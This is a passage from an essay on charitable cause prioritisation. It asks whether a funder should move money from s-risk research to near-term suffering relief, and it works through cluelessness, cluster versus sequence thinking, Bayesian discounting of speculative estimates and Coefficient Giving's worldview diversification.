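A commenter objected that a theory limited to assessable consequences can take many forms, which may conflict. For example, a donation for more humane slaughter helps animals straight away, but it may later raise the price of meat from larger animals, change how much land farmers use and increase the number of suffering wild animals. A donor who considers only the first few years would donate, while one who looks further ahead might do better to spend the money on themselves. Vinding replied that his argument doesn't depend on a time cut-off. The commenter answered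 that any other limit on which consequences count would also need a justification, and thought bracketing was a relatively promising way to find one.

The argument also requires that the first theory give no reason at all to prefer either option. If the funder thinks s-risk research is even slightly more likely to do good than harm, the theory in which they have 95% confidence favours the research, and there is no tie for Vinding to break.

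Vinding's follow-up, *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, no longer bases the choice on consequences alone. He imagines a general whose soldiers are torturing people on a large scale. A compassionate general would stop them at once, without needing a view on the long-run effects. He thinks virtue can also justify efficiency, since it seems more compassionate to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10. He suggests that giving to a charity with a strong record of preventing suffering is more virtuous than giving to one chosen at random.

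That last comparison is easier than the funder's. There is no particular reason to choose a random charity, whereas s-risk researchers are trying to prevent suffering on a vast scale, and a compassionate person might well care about its victims. An appeal to virtue gives the funder a reason to help someone even when long-run effects are unknowable. It is much less useful for choosing between patients in pain today and possible victims of a future AI, especially if one of the virtues is equal concern for everyone. A person with that virtue would want to know how each option affects future beings, and so would face the original uncertainty again.

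### Critics who doubt that cluelessness is so deep

The simplest reply to the consistency objection is to insist on a single probability. A commenter in the discussion thread *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* argues that people should always have precise degrees of belief, and that their best estimates for different problems will surely differ. The commenter also says that similar arguments for cluelessness would apply to decisions about one's own interests. Greaves notes that everyday decisions often have the same structure as her difficult cases, and she allows that a rational person might simply settle on a number and maximise expected value. For a funder who accepts this, both s-risk research and relief have definite expected values, and the enormous stakes of the research matter as much as they did before the objection.

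The forum essay *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares worries about cluelessness with radical scepticism, the doubt that the external world exists. Nobody can prove to a determined sceptic that tables and chairs exist, and people who believed only what they could prove to an opponent would believe almost nothing. The comparison is useful against anyone who treats the mere possibility of unknown effects as a reason not to act. It is less persuasive about s-risks, because no belief about a research paper's effect on astronomical suffering has ever passed a test, let alone the countless tests that beliefs about furniture pass every day.

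Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, agrees that something is wrong in these cases but attributes it instead to fragile beliefs, meaning ones that further thought would probably change. Complex cluelessness involves beliefs of this kind. For example, Lewis has a view on whether economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-term future, but he would expect his best estimate to change if he spent an hour, a week or a decade on the question, even though he would remain almost as uncertain as before. In simple cluelessness, a person's belief is stable. Nobody expects to learn whether crossing the road sooner will produce a dictator, so it makes sense to stop thinking about it.

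Lewis concludes that altruists should spend more time on such questions and less on refining estimates of immediate benefits, such as the number of children saved. His view gives the funder a reason to pay for research into whether s-risk work and relief help or harm in the long run, rather than treat the question as hopeless. But his own example suggests a limit to what this research can achieve. If ten years of thought would change the estimate without making him much more certain, the funder could pay for a long series of revised estimates, and no outcome would ever show whether they had moved in the right direction.

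A reader of Lewis's essay objected that donors who took its advice would not support malaria nets anyway. If they decided that economic growth mattered most, they should look for the charity that increases it most cheaply, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that were one chosen for preventing malaria. If they decided that they could not predict long-run effects, the reader saw no reason for those effects to influence their choice. Another participant answered that an unknown effect is different from no effect, so a donor with no idea whether nets help or harm in the long run can't treat the effect as zero.

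The critics and defenders of cluelessness also disagree about what past mistakes show. DiGiovanni argues that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that changed their verdicts, so they should expect to discover more. In an online exchange, a critic asked him for the clearest case in which one new consideration had turned people from confident that something was good to confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni suggested eating less beef, which many people concerned about animals thought was clearly good until they realised it could mean eating more chickens and fish.

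The critic replied that Tomasik had written about this problem as early as 2007, and that people had discussed for years whether warnings about dangerous AI might encourage someone to build it. On this account, altruists had known about the risks but misjudged their size, which is a more ordinary mistake than never having imagined them. The critic added that effective altruists used to talk a lot about finding new crucial considerations, but that most of their current debates are more precise versions of the ones they had in 2016. DiGiovanni answered that people had often known about a risk only in outline, and had given it too little weight because they had not worked out how the harm would happen.

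Another participant thought the movement was too young to provide good evidence. Alchemists seeking immortality discovered gunpowder, and they could hardly have assigned a sensible probability to modern warfare. The critic's examples are better evidence about the next decade or two, while the gunpowder example is better evidence about the next thousand years. So the funder has some reason to think that the unmeasured harms of relief are easier to anticipate than those of s-risk research, at least for harms that arrive soon.

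Donors can correct a misjudged risk if someone measures it, as economists could for the switch from chicken to fish, but someone has to suspect the effect first. People noticed the problem with beef by comparing how many animals it takes to produce the same amount of food. A charity that counted only the cattle it spared would have missed the problem.

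## Weighing a speculative argument against a well-tested one

One way to justify moving the $500,000 is to adopt a rule that limits the influence of very large but very uncertain estimates, so that the measured results of relief can outweigh them. Without such a rule, s-risk research ranks higher whenever it is even slightly more likely to help than to harm.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

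In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014), Holden Karnofsky described two ways of making such decisions. Sequence thinking means using one model that chains best guesses together and accepting its conclusion. Cluster thinking means weighing the conclusions of several models and limiting the influence of any uncertain one.

Karnofsky compares two imaginary charities. One vaccinates children against rotavirus, and the other does basic research meant to make it more likely that people eventually settle space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar, then discounts both estimates for their weaknesses:

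| Reason for the discount | Vaccination | Space research |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about the estimate itself | 50% | 95% |
| Doubts about the organisation's competence | 50% | 75% |
| Experts seem to prefer vaccination | none | 80% |
| Charities like the vaccination charity have a better track record | none | 95% |
| Fraction of the estimate that remains | 0.25 | 0.000125 |

Even after these discounts, space research still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high as the alternative's. A guess about how many people might one day live in space can easily produce an estimate that large.

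A cluster thinker considers the same facts but combines them differently. The calculation for space research counts in its favour, but only a little because it is so uncertain. The vaccination charity's competence, the experts' preference and the track record of similar charities all favour vaccination, and these are fairly certain in the cluster thinker's view. The cluster thinker therefore chooses vaccination, and would still choose it if the estimate for space research were a million times higher. Karnofsky says that an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty should get no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

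A model gets more weight the more robust it is, meaning the more likely its conclusion is to hold up given more information and better models. When a calculation is robust enough, both methods reach its conclusion. Karnofsky also describes "regression to normality", the rule that an argument needs more robust support the stranger its practical implications are. A cluster thinker can apply this rule by counting "what people normally do is right" as one more model.

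### The $1 million under each method

Suppose $500,000 pays for the s-risk research in the earlier illustration, where 1 unit is all the suffering in a future like today's. The research has a 51% chance of removing 10 units and a 49% chance of adding 10, for an expected reduction of 0.2 units. Suppose the same money spent on relief prevents a billionth of a unit. If the funder applies the discounts for space research to s-risk research and the discounts for vaccination to relief, the research is still worth 100,000 times as much as the relief.

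On these numbers, the research comes out ahead of relief as long as its chance of doing good is above about 50.00001%. If the chance is 49%, the research is enormously harmful under the same model. A sequence thinker therefore has to work out whether that chance is above or below 50%, and the dispute over AI safety work did not settle this. The track record of relief hardly affects the answer.

A cluster thinker might judge the main considerations like this:

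| Consideration | Favours | How robust it is |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-value calculation | Research | Low, because a small change in the odds reverses it |
| Track record | Relief, if the charity measures its effects against a comparison group | Fairly high |
| Finding and correcting harm | Relief | Fairly high for measured effects, low for distant ones |
| Taking precautions against the worst risks | Research | Moderate |
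| How few people work on the problem | Research | Moderate, because neglected work can still be harmful |
| Expert opinion | Neither clearly | Low, because few people outside the field have studied s-risks |

These judgements lean towards moving the second $500,000 to relief, but much less clearly than the considerations in Karnofsky's example favour vaccination. A funder who gave more weight to neglect and precaution could reasonably leave the money where it is. The table does not support ending the research altogether.

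### Reasons for each method

Karnofsky worries that one missing or badly estimated number can ruin a long chain of reasoning. His example is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. The argument depends on ten propositions, each of which Hanson thought was 50% to 80% likely. If each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all ten hold is about 11%. But if one of those chances should have been 1 in 100,000, the overall chance falls to about 1 in 750,000. The argument for an s-risk project is also a chain, and an overlooked harm can weaken its conclusion or even reverse it.

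Good forecasters also tend to combine models. Karnofsky quotes the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gets worried when his forecasts differ radically from those of his competitors. If one part of a forecasting system gave an answer 10 billion times as large as the others, its builders would probably look for a coding error. Forecasters' use of combined models is good evidence for cluster thinking in fields where forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes. It is weaker evidence about s-risks, because nobody has been able to check whether combining models works there.

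Karnofsky's most ambitious claim is that "outside views", such as expert opinion and the track record of similar projects, often predict which conclusion will be supported by considerations that nobody has thought of yet. He also thinks that people who break ordinary moral rules for a distant benefit often cause unexpected harm. As a simpler case, he imagines a drunk person who has calculated that jumping from a height has a high expected value. The person shouldn't try to discount the estimate for drunkenness, because they would choose the discount with the same impaired judgment. Setting a limit that no such argument can override would be safer.

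Limiting the influence of an uncertain estimate also gives its supporters a reason to test it, because independent evidence can win them more support. They would gain little from testing it if the largest estimate always decided the allocation. An s-risk research group seeking money from a cluster-thinking funder would do better to pay for an outside review than to argue that the future might contain even more minds.

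Karnofsky nevertheless thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces ideas that conventional opinion would suppress and exposes each assumption to criticism. It also counteracts people's tendency to care about as much for a thousand victims as for a million. He says he at first resisted several arguments he later accepted, including some about global catastrophic risks, because he underestimated how much work had gone into them. He prefers to explore with sequence thinking and make the final choice with cluster thinking.

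He also recommends making some bets on new ideas that are probably wrong in their current form, if the bets help people test and improve the ideas without crowding out more promising ones. This is a reason to keep funding s-risk research even if one doubts its present conclusions. His advice favours work that can expose its own mistakes, as the later experiments on inoculation prompting did.

### Adjusting an estimate for its likely error

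*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses why choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to lead to disappointment, even if the estimates are too low as often as they are too high. Suppose 100 projects are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 too high on average. When some projects are harder to estimate than others, the project with the highest estimate is especially likely to be one of the harder ones.

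Karnofsky proposed a remedy in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant scores 3.97 and the second 4.70.

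Bayesian adjustment works the same way. The donor starts with a prior, a view of how valuable actions of this kind usually are, and combines it with the new estimate. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result stays to the prior. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an estimate X has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, its adjusted value is X ÷ (1 + s²).

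| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

When the error in an estimate X is as large as X itself, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which falls as X rises above 1. A modest, fairly reliable estimate can therefore have a higher adjusted value than one 200 times as large.

Karnofsky's formula offers an answer to Pascalian reasoning, also called fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) describes a stranger in a dark alley who claims magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal assumes the offer is 99.99% likely to be false, the stranger can overcome the discount by promising more. Under the formula, a larger promise makes the offer worth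 less, because the possible error grows with it.

The adjustment moves an extremely uncertain estimate of the value of s-risk research close to the average for the comparison group, so the funder would treat the research as an ordinary project rather than a worthless or harmful one. But Karnofsky acknowledges that people can dispute the choice of group. The average charity, the average research project and the average attempt to influence the distant future might differ greatly in value.

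### How the result depends on the prior

If the prior had a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 1, the estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 would shrink only to 500. David Barry, a reader of the 2011 essay, showed why this spread matters using the example of a treatment that appears to save a life for $100 and ranks among the top 5% of programmes. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of 10, the figure is about $260.

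The philosopher Toby Ord made a different objection in a comment on the same essay. He accepted that donors should adjust estimates but denied that a normal or log-normal prior suits cases like Pascal's mugging. Extreme values are almost impossible under a normal distribution but only rare under a "fat-tailed" one.

Suppose 999 in every 1,000 actions come from the original bell curve, and the remaining one comes from a curve 1,000 times as wide. An estimate of 5 with an error of 1 still shrinks to about 2.5. The estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 now shrinks to about 0.45 instead of 0.001. Nearly all of that 0.45 comes from the chance of about 1 in 1,100 that the action came from the wider curve, in which case it is worth 500 on average.

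The modest estimate still ends up higher here, but it wouldn't if the rare actions came from a curve 1 million times as wide. An estimate of 1 million with an error of 1 million would then shrink only to about 450. If the rare actions were also 1,000 times rarer, the result would fall to 0.45. Large claims therefore lose their advantage only if the probability of extreme values falls at least as fast as their size grows.

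The funder can't determine from data whether the distribution of charity cost-effectiveness has a very fat tail. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* finds that estimates for global health programmes fit both a Pareto distribution, which has such a tail, and a log-normal distribution, which has a thinner one. The two differ noticeably only among the most extreme values, where there are few observations, and s-risk research would lie far beyond any of those observations.

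Hanson has suggested a theoretical reason why the probability might fall that fast. Only a small fraction of agents can control the fate of a very large number of others, so anyone who seems to have that control should start by doubting it. *Should altruists prioritize the far future?* accepts this "leverage penalty" as a possible answer to Pascal's mugging. But Tomasik points out that even a small chance that the penalty is wrong would let the huge stakes dominate the calculation again. He adds that this reply is itself a fanatical wager, and may mean that expected-value calculations have reached the limit of their usefulness.

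Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, replied that his conclusion doesn't require a normal prior, because an estimate vague enough to be compatible with almost any value will barely change a reasonably informative prior of any shape. He later noted that his worked example used medians because extremely fat tails gave unrealistically high means. He believed the same point held for means but had not built an example to show it. This gap is serious because expected value is a mean, and in the calculation above the fat tail raises the mean more than 400-fold while leaving the median close to zero.

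Karnofsky's better reply is that the prior should describe the expected values of actions, not their outcomes. A naive investor who makes 100 investments may gain enormously from several of them, although each was a bad bet when it was made. Similarly, the future may contain astronomical amounts of suffering even if very few actions available today have an astronomical expected effect on it.

Other writers choose a narrow prior for practical reasons. *A case for ignoring unawareness* assumes that the difference in value between two actions is usually no larger than the range of welfare one individual might experience. Under this assumption, evidence about malaria nets can change a donor's mind, but speculation about the nets' effect on the distant future hardly can. The essay makes an exception for cases such as voting, where good evidence supports both the small probability of changing the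 result and the size of the effect. It treats the narrow prior as a permissible choice, not as something the evidence supports. A funder who makes that choice comes close to assuming that s-risk research can't matter much more than relief.

### Objections to cluster thinking

If the weight of an argument is limited, a discovery that ought to matter may not change the decision. In a comment on the 2014 essay for GiveWell, Robert Wiblin imagines people who believe that the solar system is all that exists. They give space research the maximum score for importance but prefer another charity overall. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10<sup>22</sup> times larger. Space research already has the maximum score, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin suspects that cluster thinking makes fewer mistakes than sequence thinking, but that its mistakes occur in the cases with the highest stakes.

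Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might also leave the decision unchanged. That is plausible if the main doubt is whether the charity can affect space settlement, because a larger universe doesn't make its plan more likely to work. It is less plausible if the plan is sound and the only doubt is how much the result would matter.

His formula for combining models has a related problem, which another commenter, Nick Beckstead, pointed out. Suppose one model values an action at 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and another values it at 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The two estimates are equally precise relative to their size, but the formula gives about 1,089 because it weights each model by the inverse of its squared standard deviation. Beckstead thought the combined value should be much closer to 10,000. He also worried that cluster thinking makes it easy to rationalise,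 because a person who loses one of ten arguments can always say that nine remain.

Counting considerations can also mislead when several depend on the same evidence. An organisation's quality, its track record and expert opinion may all reflect the same few published studies, and a funder who counts them separately counts those studies three times. Karnofsky's original formula assumed that the errors of different models were uncorrelated, and he later linked to a version that relaxes this assumption. A funder using a table like the one above should ask which rows would change if one piece of evidence proved wrong.

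Common sense also has a poor record on whose suffering matters. For much of history, most people have given little thought to strangers in distant countries, and less to animals. Karnofsky concedes that regression to normality can encourage people to conform to highly problematic beliefs. His 2011 essay even criticised relying only on rough estimates because it would lead altruists to spend nearly everything on people they knew little about, instead of on their families and communities. Yet GiveWell recommends charities that help strangers in poor countries.

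He answers that robust evidence can overcome conventional opinion. He came to take the case for helping people in poor countries more seriously after learning that the differences in wealth were very large, that some programmes had stood up well to sceptical review, and that aid agencies had helped eradicate smallpox. The available evidence about s-risks is much weaker, but the funder can separate the question of whether a digital mind's suffering would matter from the question of whether a complicated plan to prevent it is likely to work. Common sense may be a poor guide to the first question but a better guide to the second.

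DiGiovanni doubts even that, because he rejects Karnofsky's claim about undiscovered considerations. In the dispute about beef, the stranger arguments could have reversed the obvious conclusion. DiGiovanni considers any success that conventional choices have had in familiar settings very weak evidence about their effects on a cosmic scale.

Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, suggests using the considerations people have already found to predict the ones they haven't. He imagines a boy who discovers five considerations about donating blood and scores them +3, −5, −2, +10 and −1. Their average is +1, with a standard error of 2.6, so they are almost no help in predicting the next one. Nearly every consideration about starting fights with strangers is negative, so the next one probably will be too. The method needs many fairly independent considerations, and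 Vinding objected that new ones may change the meaning of the old ones. AI safety work looks more like the blood donation case, since several considerations have already changed people's view of whether it reduces s-risks.

### Tomasik on short-term and far-future suffering

Tomasik's *Should altruists focus on reducing short-term or far-future suffering?* (2015) applies both methods to a choice very close to the funder's. The essay, published on the website Reducing Suffering, compares the Humane Slaughter Association, which makes the deaths of millions of animals less painful, with the Foundational Research Institute, which Tomasik helped found and which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

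He begins with a sequence argument. Suppose the short-term charity helps a billion animals, while the future may contain 10<sup>38</sup> beings living for 10<sup>10</sup> years. Both charities affect that future, but the research charity is 1% better at improving it. The research charity then does more good overall if a charity can influence more than about 10<sup>−37</sup> of the future. Even a judgement that is right only 50.0000000001% of the time could justify the research.

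Tomasik thinks this argument probably succeeds on its own terms, but he is wary of it because he has often found that one more consideration reverses such a conclusion. Philosophical research also attracts people who enjoy it and so have a motive to believe it is important. The research can also backfire, because most people don't share his priority of reducing suffering, and insights about the future may help them spread life, and suffering with it, through space. In the research's favor, few people work on the distant future, so good opportunities may remain, and researchers who study long-run effects can change course if they find a better way to help.

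His strongest argument against extreme claims is that every charity has indirect effects. His 2013 essay uses the example of safer seat belts, which prevent deaths, but the survivors eat meat, which harms animals. More driving leads to more car parks, which leave less room for suffering wild animals, but it also worsens climate change and perhaps political conflict. If ordinary projects all influence the distant future, then research aimed at the future is not the only work with astronomical stakes.

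Suppose one charity's direct effects are worth 1,000 and another's are worth 1, but each also has indirect effects worth 100. Counting the indirect effects reduces the ratio between them from 1,000 to about 11. Tomasik suspects that many charities differ in expected value by a factor of at most 10 to 100, and that charities in the same field usually differ by less than a factor of 5. He adds that some charities do net harm.

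Narrowing the ratio doesn't necessarily change the choice. In the last example, the first charity is still better by 999 units. In Tomasik's sketch of the far future, choosing the short-term charity sacrifices only about 1% of the value, but that is still an astronomical amount. His argument removes the impression that relief achieves almost nothing compared with research, but it isn't a reason for someone who maximises expected value to choose relief. It also does little to reduce the worry about backfire, because the indirect effects of either option may be harmful.

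In 2013, Tomasik favored actions that do good across many scenarios, such as promoting international cooperation, democratic institutions and careful reflection about ethics. He left out economic growth and faster technology because they could increase dangers as well as the ability to deal with them. He supported this approach with the example of an altruist in 1800 trying to help people centuries later. The altruist would almost certainly have failed to guess which specific problems would matter, but could have promoted peace and better institutions.

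Tomasik favours broad improvements because he thinks they have a higher expected value than a gamble on one detailed prediction. This is different from choosing whatever is least likely to do harm. He notes that someone who wanted only to be sure of doing some good could play chess with people in a care home. DiGiovanni replies that the altruist in 1800 would have relied on familiar social forces, which may not determine how much suffering there is in a future shaped by advanced AI.

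Tomasik divides his resources even though he accepts that work on the far future probably has more expected value, because he also feels that he must do something about the extreme suffering that exists now. He describes himself as having two sets of values and gives at least about 40% of his resources to short-term work. That percentage reflects the strength of his own feelings, so a funder who doesn't share them would need another reason to adopt it.

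## Setting the shares of a divided budget

Other funders have looked for reasons to divide their money that, unlike Tomasik's, don't depend on the strength of their feelings. The best-known approach is worldview diversification, which means dividing resources among several worldviews the funder finds plausible, rather than giving everything to the one that looks best. A worldview is a set of moral, empirical and methodological assumptions that favours certain causes.

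Dividing the budget between worldviews can protect a share for near-term relief, but only if the funder sets the shares by how credible each worldview is. If the funder sets them by the size of the stakes, s-risk research gets almost the whole budget.

### How Open Philanthropy came to divide its money

Open Philanthropy adopted worldview diversification in 2016 because it couldn't settle some of its most important comparisons. On the estimates it used, about $100 given to the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the loss of one year of human life, while campaigns against cages provided the equivalent of a year of hen life for about $0.01. The campaigns would be 10,000 times as good per dollar to someone who values the two years equally, but worthless to someone who thinks chickens can't suffer. Only a narrow range of views in between makes the two options roughly equal.

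One argument for funding both is that returns diminish. Open Philanthropy guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spreading the money evenly achieves 14 units. Spending it all on the best worldview achieves 10, because ten times the money only doubles the 5. But if the best worldview were 1,000 times as good as the others, concentrating the money would achieve 2,000 units and spreading it would achieve 1,009. Open Philanthropy accepted that its argument fails when one worldview's opportunities are better by orders of magnitude.

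It also made an ethical argument. If people with different values agreed on how to use their money before they knew which of them would be rich, each might want the rich one to spend something on everyone's favourite causes. The rich person might then achieve half as much for their own cause, while the others would gain far more than they could have achieved alone. Dividing the money also had practical benefits, such as having experienced staff in several fields if Open Philanthropy changed its mind.

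In 2018 Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its capital into pools, each with its own standard for judging grants. It expected at least half to go to improving the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Its board members shared a strong intuition that this 10% mattered, partly because they worried about deceiving themselves if they funded only ambitious, speculative work. Open Philanthropy mentioned efforts to prevent a vast future full of suffering only in passing, and considered them a much narrower target than preventing extinction.

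The current statement, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, names four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing generally gives priority to evidence, feedback and measurable improvements in people's lives, often among the very poor.
- Global Catastrophic Risk aims to prevent unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- Scientific and Technological Progress emphasises improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another.
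- Animal-Inclusive extends moral concern to animals other than humans.

Coefficient Giving now considers the most compelling reason for dividing a budget to be that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no obvious common scale. Diminishing returns are now a supporting argument. Its 2018 plan had already illustrated the problem with chickens. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts 1% as much as a person and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken's life is worth 0.5% on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. Measured in chicken lives, a human life is worth 100 if chickens count and an unlimited number if they don't, so the average is unlimited and people always come first. Changing the unit reverses the answer even though the donor's beliefs stay the same.

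Coefficient Giving therefore generally sets shares by how credible it finds each worldview overall. It admits that this fails to maximise impact by any single standard, that philosophers dispute the claim about incommensurable values, and that it has no precise formula.

### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the amounts for those two fields, and its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) gives a combined figure for people and farm animals.

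| Area, 2025 | Amount | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| People and farm animals | Over $400 million | 40% |
| AI safety and security | $351 million | 35% |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | 6% |
| Everything else | About $180 million | 18% |

The three publications may count grants differently, so the shares are rough. The shares also don't show whether long-term work received the half that Open Philanthropy expected in 2018, because some of the remaining money may have funded such work.

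Both sides have grown since. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. It also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a "one-off surge". A few months later, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced further money that brought the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, global health has received the largest share of giving over the longer run by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money.

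None of the four worldviews mentions s-risks. The spending figures don't show whether Coefficient Giving funds s-risk research, because they don't separate it from other AI safety work.

### Shares based on stakes

Suppose each doubling of a cause's budget does the same amount of good, which economists call logarithmic returns. The stakes of a cause are the good that one doubling does, written R for research and N for relief. If research gets a share *x* of the budget and relief gets the rest, the total good is R × log₂(*x*) + N × log₂(1 − *x*), plus a constant that depends on the size of the budget. The total is highest when the last dollar given to each cause does the same amount of good, so that R ÷ *x* = N ÷ (1 − *x*). This gives *x* = R ÷ (R + N), so the best shares are proportional to the stakes.

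If research has three times the stakes of relief, it should get 75% of the money and relief 25%. If it has 1,000 times the stakes, it should get 99.9% and relief 0.1%, or about $1,000 of the funder's $1 million.

Open Philanthropy's guess that ten times the money does twice the good makes the shares even more lopsided. If that pattern holds at every budget size, relief gets 17% when the ratio of stakes is 3 to 1 and 0.005%, or about $51, when it is 1,000 to 1. Diminishing returns are a good reason to divide money between causes with similar stakes, but they still leave almost nothing for relief when the other cause might prevent astronomical suffering.

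The formula for all these shares applies only if the research does good on average. If it does harm on average, it should get nothing.

### Shares based on credence

Under a credence rule, each worldview gets a share equal to the funder's confidence in it. With 60% confidence in a worldview that favours research and 40% in one that favours relief, the funder gives $600,000 to research and $400,000 to relief. The shares are the same whether the stakes differ by a factor of 3 or 1,000.

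In its 2018 plan, Open Philanthropy considered a case in which a funder has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but B's opportunities are 1,000 times as good if B is correct. Dividing the budget in proportion to credence gives B 20%. Dividing it in proportion to credence multiplied by stakes, assuming logarithmic returns, gives B 99.6%. Open Philanthropy expected to choose a share between the two but had no formula for setting it.

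If the stakes of the two causes can be compared, ignoring them means doing less good. With stakes of 1,000 to 1 and logarithmic returns, the 60/40 split falls short of the best split by about 727 times the benefit of doubling the relief budget. A funder can reject that calculation if they think the two causes have no common scale, but otherwise they need some other reason to accept such a large loss.

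### How other donors' spending changes the answer

The formula for logarithmic returns also assumes that neither cause has any other donors. But GiveWell alone committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to commit around $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). A $1 million gift would add about a quarter of 1% to the 2025 total, so the last dollar of the gift would do almost as much good as the first.

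Suppose, for illustration, that other donors give $2 million a year to s-risk research and $418 million to relief, and that doubling either budget would do the same amount of good. The first dollar the funder gives to research then does 209 times as much good as a dollar given to relief, and the last dollar of the funder's $1 million still does 139 times as much. So the funder should give everything to research, even though the two causes have equal stakes.

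A split does the most good only in a narrow range, when the stakes of relief are between 139 and about 210 times those of research. The funder should move nothing to relief below that range and everything above it.

A small donor therefore has less reason to split than a foundation. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought diversification made no sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000. Coefficient Giving still says that smaller donors may do well to choose one area. Donors who want a mix anyway can give to a pooled fund. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that Rethink Priorities has launched one, the Cross-Cause Fund.

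The funder with $1 million is a small donor to global health but a large one to s-risk research. Moving the $500,000 from s-risk research to a large malaria charity might end several projects at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but would add little to the charity's budget.

The next dollar has more influence because the field is small, but that influence can be good or bad. A funder who makes a harmful project possible is responsible for more harm than one who adds slightly to a crowded field. A field with few researchers also can't always spend extra money well. For instance, a large grant for work on safe Pareto improvements might have to wait until there are more trained researchers.

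S-risk research may also be less neglected than it looks from its budget, since a team in an Anthropic fellowship independently developed inoculation prompting. If mainstream AI safety researchers would soon make the same discoveries, the funder should compare relief with mainstream AI safety, which receives over $1 billion a year from Coefficient Giving alone.

Reid acknowledges that more funding also lowers the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's next grants, though he still expects GiveWell to find more good opportunities than it can pay for. A funder who wants to reduce suffering might do better by funding relief that large donors have overlooked, perhaps including some kinds of pain treatment.

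### Sempere's objection to fixed pools

Sempere argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that funders who give each cause a fixed amount every year will contradict themselves about what the causes are worth. He measures the good done by one cause in "greens" and by the other in "reds", and compares grants of the same size.

In the first year, the funder pays for a grant that yields 10 greens and turns down one that would yield 2 reds. The funder also pays for a grant that yields 3 reds and turns down one that would yield 5 greens. The first choice implies that one green is worth more than 0.2 reds, and the second implies that it is worth less than 0.6 reds.

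The next year brings worse green opportunities and better red ones, but the budgets stay the same. Suppose the funder now pays for a grant that yields 2 greens and turns down one that would yield 4 reds. That implies a green is worth more than 2 reds, which contradicts the first year's choices. Moving one grant's worth of money each year would have helped both causes:

| Change | Greens | Reds |
|---|---|---|
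| Year one: move money from red to green | +5 | −3 |
| Year two: move money from green to red | −2 | +4 |
| Total | +3 | +1 |

One reply is to let advocates of the different worldviews trade money. Sempere considers this a stopgap, because the terms would depend on arbitrary things such as how stubbornly each side negotiates. He would rather have funders estimate the relative value of different causes and use the same exchange rate between them every year. He thinks better estimates would cost a large foundation less than $10 million, but says estimation is still very rudimentary for speculative long-term work.

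His own example shows that funders can avoid some of the waste without an exchange rate. To find the better plan, the funder only has to compare green grants with each other and red grants with each other. S-risk researchers might be able to say that this year's proposals are unusually good, even if they can't say how many treated patients one of them is worth. Letting each pool save money in a poor year would also help, which the 2018 plan allowed.

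In its 2025 letter, Coefficient Giving says it tries to equalise the value of the last dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas", so it doesn't follow the simple version that Sempere attacks. It says it still faces some budget decisions in which one worldview's gain is another's loss. GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving renewed its support for GiveWell's global health work partly because the two organisations' cost-effectiveness thresholds had become about the same. Money can also move between causes. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces one such pledge to pay for malaria nets.

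### Bargaining between worldviews

Philosophers sometimes imagine a moral parliament, in which each worldview has delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it and the delegates negotiate over what to do. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies how to choose between causes, point out that the final spending may then look quite different from the initial shares. They describe several kinds of bargain:

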